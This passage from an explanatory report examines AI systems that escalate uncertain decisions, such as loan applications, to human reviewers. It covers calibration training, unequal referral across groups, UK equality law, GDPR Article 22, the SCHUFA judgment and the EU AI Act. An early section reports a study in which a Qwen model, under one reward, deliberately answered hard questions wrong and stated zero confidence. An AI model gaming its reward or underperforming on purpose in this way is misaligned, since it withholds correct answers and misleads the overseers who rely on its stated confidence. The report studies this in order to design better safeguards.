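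The remaining defence is to keep the uncertainty score out of the training reward, so that training doesn't encourage the model to change it. Damani and colleagues' results are evidence against always doing this, since their best-calibrated model was trained on its own stated confidence. Their reward compared that confidence with the outcome, so high confidence increased the reward only when the model was right, whereas a penalty for each escalation applies regardless of the outcome.

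Even a reward that uses the outcome can go wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied what happens when a developer multiplies the Brier score by a weight k before subtracting it. A model that has a chance p of being right, and states it honestly, earns on average

p − k × p(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0. When k is 1, an honest answer scores p² on average, where p is the model's chance of being right, so an honest answer does better whenever p is above 0. When k is 2, an honest answer scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. On those questions, the model scores higher by answering wrong on purpose and stating zero confidence.

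A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did this. With k at 2, its accuracy on one set of hard questions was 10%, compared with 21% when it was rewarded only for right answers. On easy questions, its accuracy was 53% instead of 63%. With k at 1, accuracy hardly changed. In a system with escalation, the abandoned questions would at least go to a person because the model's stated confidence is near zero, but reviewers would get many cases that the model could have solved. Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' scoring over a range of targets produces rewards without this flaw.

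Ma and colleagues instead reward the answer and the stated confidence separately, so each reward adjusts only the part of the text it scores. On five mathematics benchmarks, this cut calibration error from 43.5 to 12.8 points and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Leaving a confidence score out of the reward doesn't fully protect it from inflation, because training on right answers alone can still raise confidence. A developer could train the model's stated confidence to match outcomes and keep a second score, such as semantic entropy, out of every reward as a check. If an update raises the stated confidence on cases where the second score still indicates high uncertainty, a person should review a sample of those cases before the new model decides any of them alone.

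## Unequal referral and what the law asks of human review

The lender applies the same 0.4-bit threshold to everyone, but it can refer one group far more often than another. Suppose 90% of the applicants in each of two groups would repay. The first group has long credit histories, so the model can separate good risks from bad ones. It gives nine in ten of these applicants a 97% chance of repaying and the rest a 27% chance. The second group arrived in the country recently and has almost no credit history, so the model gives every applicant a 90% chance.

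The probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But a probability of 97% has an entropy of 0.19 bits and a probability of 90% has 0.47 bits, so the system sends a tenth of the first group and all of the second to human review.

A shortage of data can also make a model refer too few of a group's files. If the model has seen few people like the applicant, it may extrapolate to an extreme probability and make a confident error instead of referring the file. A low referral rate therefore doesn't show that a group is getting good decisions.

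### Two groups of 1,000

In a less extreme example, the system escalates 8% of group A's files and 20% of group B's. To isolate the effect of referral, we assume that error and refusal rates depend only on whether the system or a human decides the file, not on the applicant's group.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who wait two days for an underwriter | 80 | 200 |
| Errors in automatic decisions (2.5%) | 23 | 20 |
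| Errors in underwriters' decisions (15%) | 12 | 30 |
| Total errors | 35 | 50 |
| Automatic refusals (10%) | 92 | 80 |
| Underwriters' refusals (30%) | 24 | 60 |
| Total refusals | 116 | 140 |

Group B has 15 more errors and 24 more refusals because more of its files are in the difficult pile. The table assumes that everyone waits for an answer. If one in ten gave up, group B would lose 20 applicants and group A would lose eight.

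Referral may still be good for group B, because the model would have got 25% of the escalated files wrong if it had decided them itself.

| Who decides the escalated files | Errors in A | Errors in B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 43 | 70 | 27 |
| Underwriters who are equally good with both groups | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Underwriters who are no better than the model with group B | 35 | 70 | 35 |

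Review narrows the gap in errors if the underwriters are good, but widens it if they misjudge group B, whose applicants then wait longer without benefit. A lender therefore needs error rates by group for both the system and the underwriters, as well as referral rates.

### When escalation widens the gap

The automatic decisions can also become less equal. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

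Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models withheld more answers, but the worst-performing group's accuracy rose less or fell. In a task that involved judging how two sentences relate, answering only the half of cases the model was most confident about raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% in the worst. The worst group's error rate was one and a half times the second-worst group's before the change and five times after it. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell.

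Sending doubtful cases to human review lowers a model's accuracy on the remaining cases if the model is confident about a larger share of its mistakes than of its right answers. Suppose it gets 40 of a group's 100 cases wrong, and is confident about 30 of those mistakes and 30 of its 60 right answers. Sending the 40 doubtful cases to review leaves 60, half of them wrong, so the model's error rate for the group rises from 40% to 50%.

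Jones and colleagues also trained models to perform about equally well on every group when no cases were withheld. Withholding uncertain cases then improved accuracy for all groups. This training needs group labels, which many developers don't have. The study used image and text models from 2020 or earlier, on datasets known to contain misleading cues, and it didn't measure what people would have done with the withheld cases. A lender would have to check whether its own model has the same problem.

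### Is an entropy threshold discriminatory?

Sargeant and colleagues apply the UK's Equality Act 2010 to systems that use an entropy threshold. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and the law allows no justification for it, with narrow exceptions. They think a direct discrimination claim would probably fail, though they accept that the question is open. A criterion can stand in for a characteristic if the two correspond almost exactly, as pregnancy does with being female, but entropy also depends on data quality, conflicting information and how well the model fits.

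Indirect discrimination is the likelier claim. It has three stages:

1. The claimant identifies a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone. The rule "withhold the prediction if entropy reaches the threshold" qualifies.
2. The claimant shows that the rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that longer waits and less consistent decisions are enough. The case is stronger if the high entropy comes from poor calibration, which the organization could have corrected.
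3. The organization can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as fewer wrong refusals. It needs evidence that people really do make fewer errors on these cases, and that less discriminatory alternatives would not work.

The lender could defend itself at the third stage with figures like those in the second row of the error table, where review prevents 20 errors in group B. It would struggle to do so with figures like those in the last row. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the evidence on human overrides, such as the study of bail judges, would fully support the defence.

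Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show the prediction with a warning than to withhold it. A warning keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the model's information, so it is easier to defend as proportionate. But a loan officer might see a warning on a "low risk" prediction, become suspicious, and refuse an applicant whom the model would have approved. If officers did this more often to one group, the warning could be unlawful. Sargeant and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that warnings improve decisions, and they call for research on whether warnings lead to different override rates across groups.

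Their argument applies only partly to the lender, because a person makes every decision in both of their designs, while the lender's system decides 80% of files alone. Showing underwriters the prediction on the other 20% would preserve the information, but those applicants would still wait two days.

Public bodies have an additional duty to consider equality before they use a system. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The claimant didn't have to prove that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body buying a tool to predict reoffending should ask the supplier how well calibrated it is within each group.

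### Changing the scores or the threshold by group

Recalibration by group corrects probabilities that are wrong for a particular group. If the model gives some group B applicants a 90% chance of repaying when 95% of them do, correcting the figure lowers the entropy of each prediction from 0.47 bits to 0.29, and the system can approve these applicants without a review.

This doesn't help applicants whose 90% confidence score is accurate, like the recent arrivals with no credit history. It also takes a lot of data, and the lender has little for group B. If 190 of 200 such applicants repaid, the true rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 98%, and the 92% confidence limit falls within that range. If the model is overconfident about the group, recalibration will increase referrals.

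A lender could instead give each group its own threshold. To refer only 8% of group B, it would have to let the system decide another 120 files. If the model got 20% of those wrong, group B would have 44 errors in 920 automatic decisions, or 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for group A. Referring 20% of group A instead would take another 40 hours of underwriters' time, mostly spent reviewing sound decisions. As long as the model is less informative about one group, equal referral rates will usually leave that group with a higher error rate.

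Chow's rule can justify a looser threshold for a group that reviewers judge less accurately. But the lender would then send fewer group B files to its underwriters because they are bad at judging those files. It should try to train the underwriters first.

Recalibration and group-specific thresholds are also open to a legal objection, although Sargeant and colleagues list both among the less discriminatory alternatives. A system that looks up an applicant's ethnicity to choose a threshold treats people differently because of their ethnicity, which could be direct discrimination against whichever group fares worse.

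Measuring referral rates by ethnicity is easier to defend than using ethnicity in each decision. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended an exception that lets organizations process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception now covers organizations that use AI systems as well as those that supply them. Under such an exception, a lender could measure referral rates by ethnicity, then recalibrate by length of credit history, which is not a protected characteristic. It could also use software to request bank statements from every applicant with a short history before the model scores the file. If the statements predict repayment, this would address the cause of the uncertainty.

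### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Discrimination law is about who ends up worse off, while data protection law also regulates whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

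In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's top court held that the GDPR's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody invokes the right. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide the same safeguards.

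Escalating only uncertain cases doesn't satisfy Article 22 by itself. If a model predicts with 99% confidence that an applicant will default and the system refuses the loan, the decision is solely automated, however accurate the model is. The lender needs one of the exceptions and has to offer human review to applicants whose cases weren't escalated. The contract exception may be hard to use because the lender already employs underwriters who could make the decision.

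Uber was fined €825 million over its automated treatment of drivers. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the company's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and could deactivate them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator examined the period from 2018 to 2022, and its deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Uber said it would appeal. An uncertainty threshold, which wasn't at issue in the case, would not have sent a decision to human review if the software was confident about it.

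The CJEU case is also relevant to files that a person reviews. A woman, OQ, was refused a loan after a credit agency, SCHUFA, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

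The judgment concerned a score passed from one company to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when a lender's own underwriter reviews its own model's proposal. But the reasoning suggests that adding a reviewer isn't enough if the reviewer almost always follows the score. The court didn't say how often a reviewer has to disagree. As the permission-prompt example showed, an approval rate can't distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves without checking, so the lender would need other evidence that its underwriters examine the files.

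### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Sargeant and colleagues explain that the law now permits such decisions by default. The main exception is significant decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which remain restricted. A lender that used ethnicity in its threshold might therefore lose the freedom to automate those decisions.

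Escalating only uncertain cases fits this law much better. The lender's system can refuse a loan at 99% confidence without prior human review, provided the lender tells applicants about the automated decision and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest it. The protection then depends on applicants knowing they can object and making the effort to do so.

The test matters more for escalated files, because if the underwriter's involvement is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated and these safeguards don't apply. Sargeant and colleagues warn that this gives companies a reason to add a token reviewer, which could leave an applicant with neither a real review nor the right to request one. They suggest that companies record the entropy, whether the trigger fired, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed.

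The law gives little guidance on what "meaningful" means. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes that the Act leaves the word undefined but lets ministers clarify it in regulations. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces one further requirement, that anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This makes review by an underwriter who sees little beyond the model's score less likely to count as meaningful. The UK's data protection regulator updated its draft guidance in March 2026, but its guidance was still "forthcoming" in November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

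### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates a system's design as well as its use. Euronews (2025) reports that the Act's "high-risk" uses include assessing loan applications. The European Commission's current official text of *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The supplier has to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it in any particular situation and stop it.

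Overseers must also be able to stay alert to the risk of automation bias, the Act's term for trusting the output too readily. This provision does not require proof that reviewers catch errors. Article 26(2) separately sets competence and training requirements for organizations that use high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review every decision. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so it could include an uncertainty trigger. But a trigger alone probably isn't enough, because overseers must also be able to notice when the system is going wrong and reverse its confident decisions. The lender would need something like its random audit, and a way for underwriters to reopen files the system has already decided.

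Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, even if the software reports 99.9% confidence, so sending only uncertain matches to reviewers doesn't meet the requirement. Law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

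None of these high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system in use before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that launched its model in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years, though the GDPR already applies to it.

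### Sending every refusal to a person

A lender working under both EU and UK law could add a second trigger that sends every proposed refusal to an underwriter, whatever the system's confidence. In the example with two groups, the system refused 172 applicants on its own. At twenty minutes each, reviewing them would take 57 hours, on top of 93 hours for the 280 uncertain files. Group B's referral rate would still be higher, at 28% compared with 17% for the other group, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.6.

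Most of the added files would be correct refusals, and reviewers who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them. If the underwriters confirmed these refusals without reading the files, the decisions might still count as solely automated under either law. The lender could check for this by including some refusals it knows are wrong.

Approvals would remain automatic. A loan contract has legal effects, so Article 22 can cover approvals too, and the lender would still need an exception in the EU. Approved applicants have less reason to object, unless they later find they can't afford the repayments.
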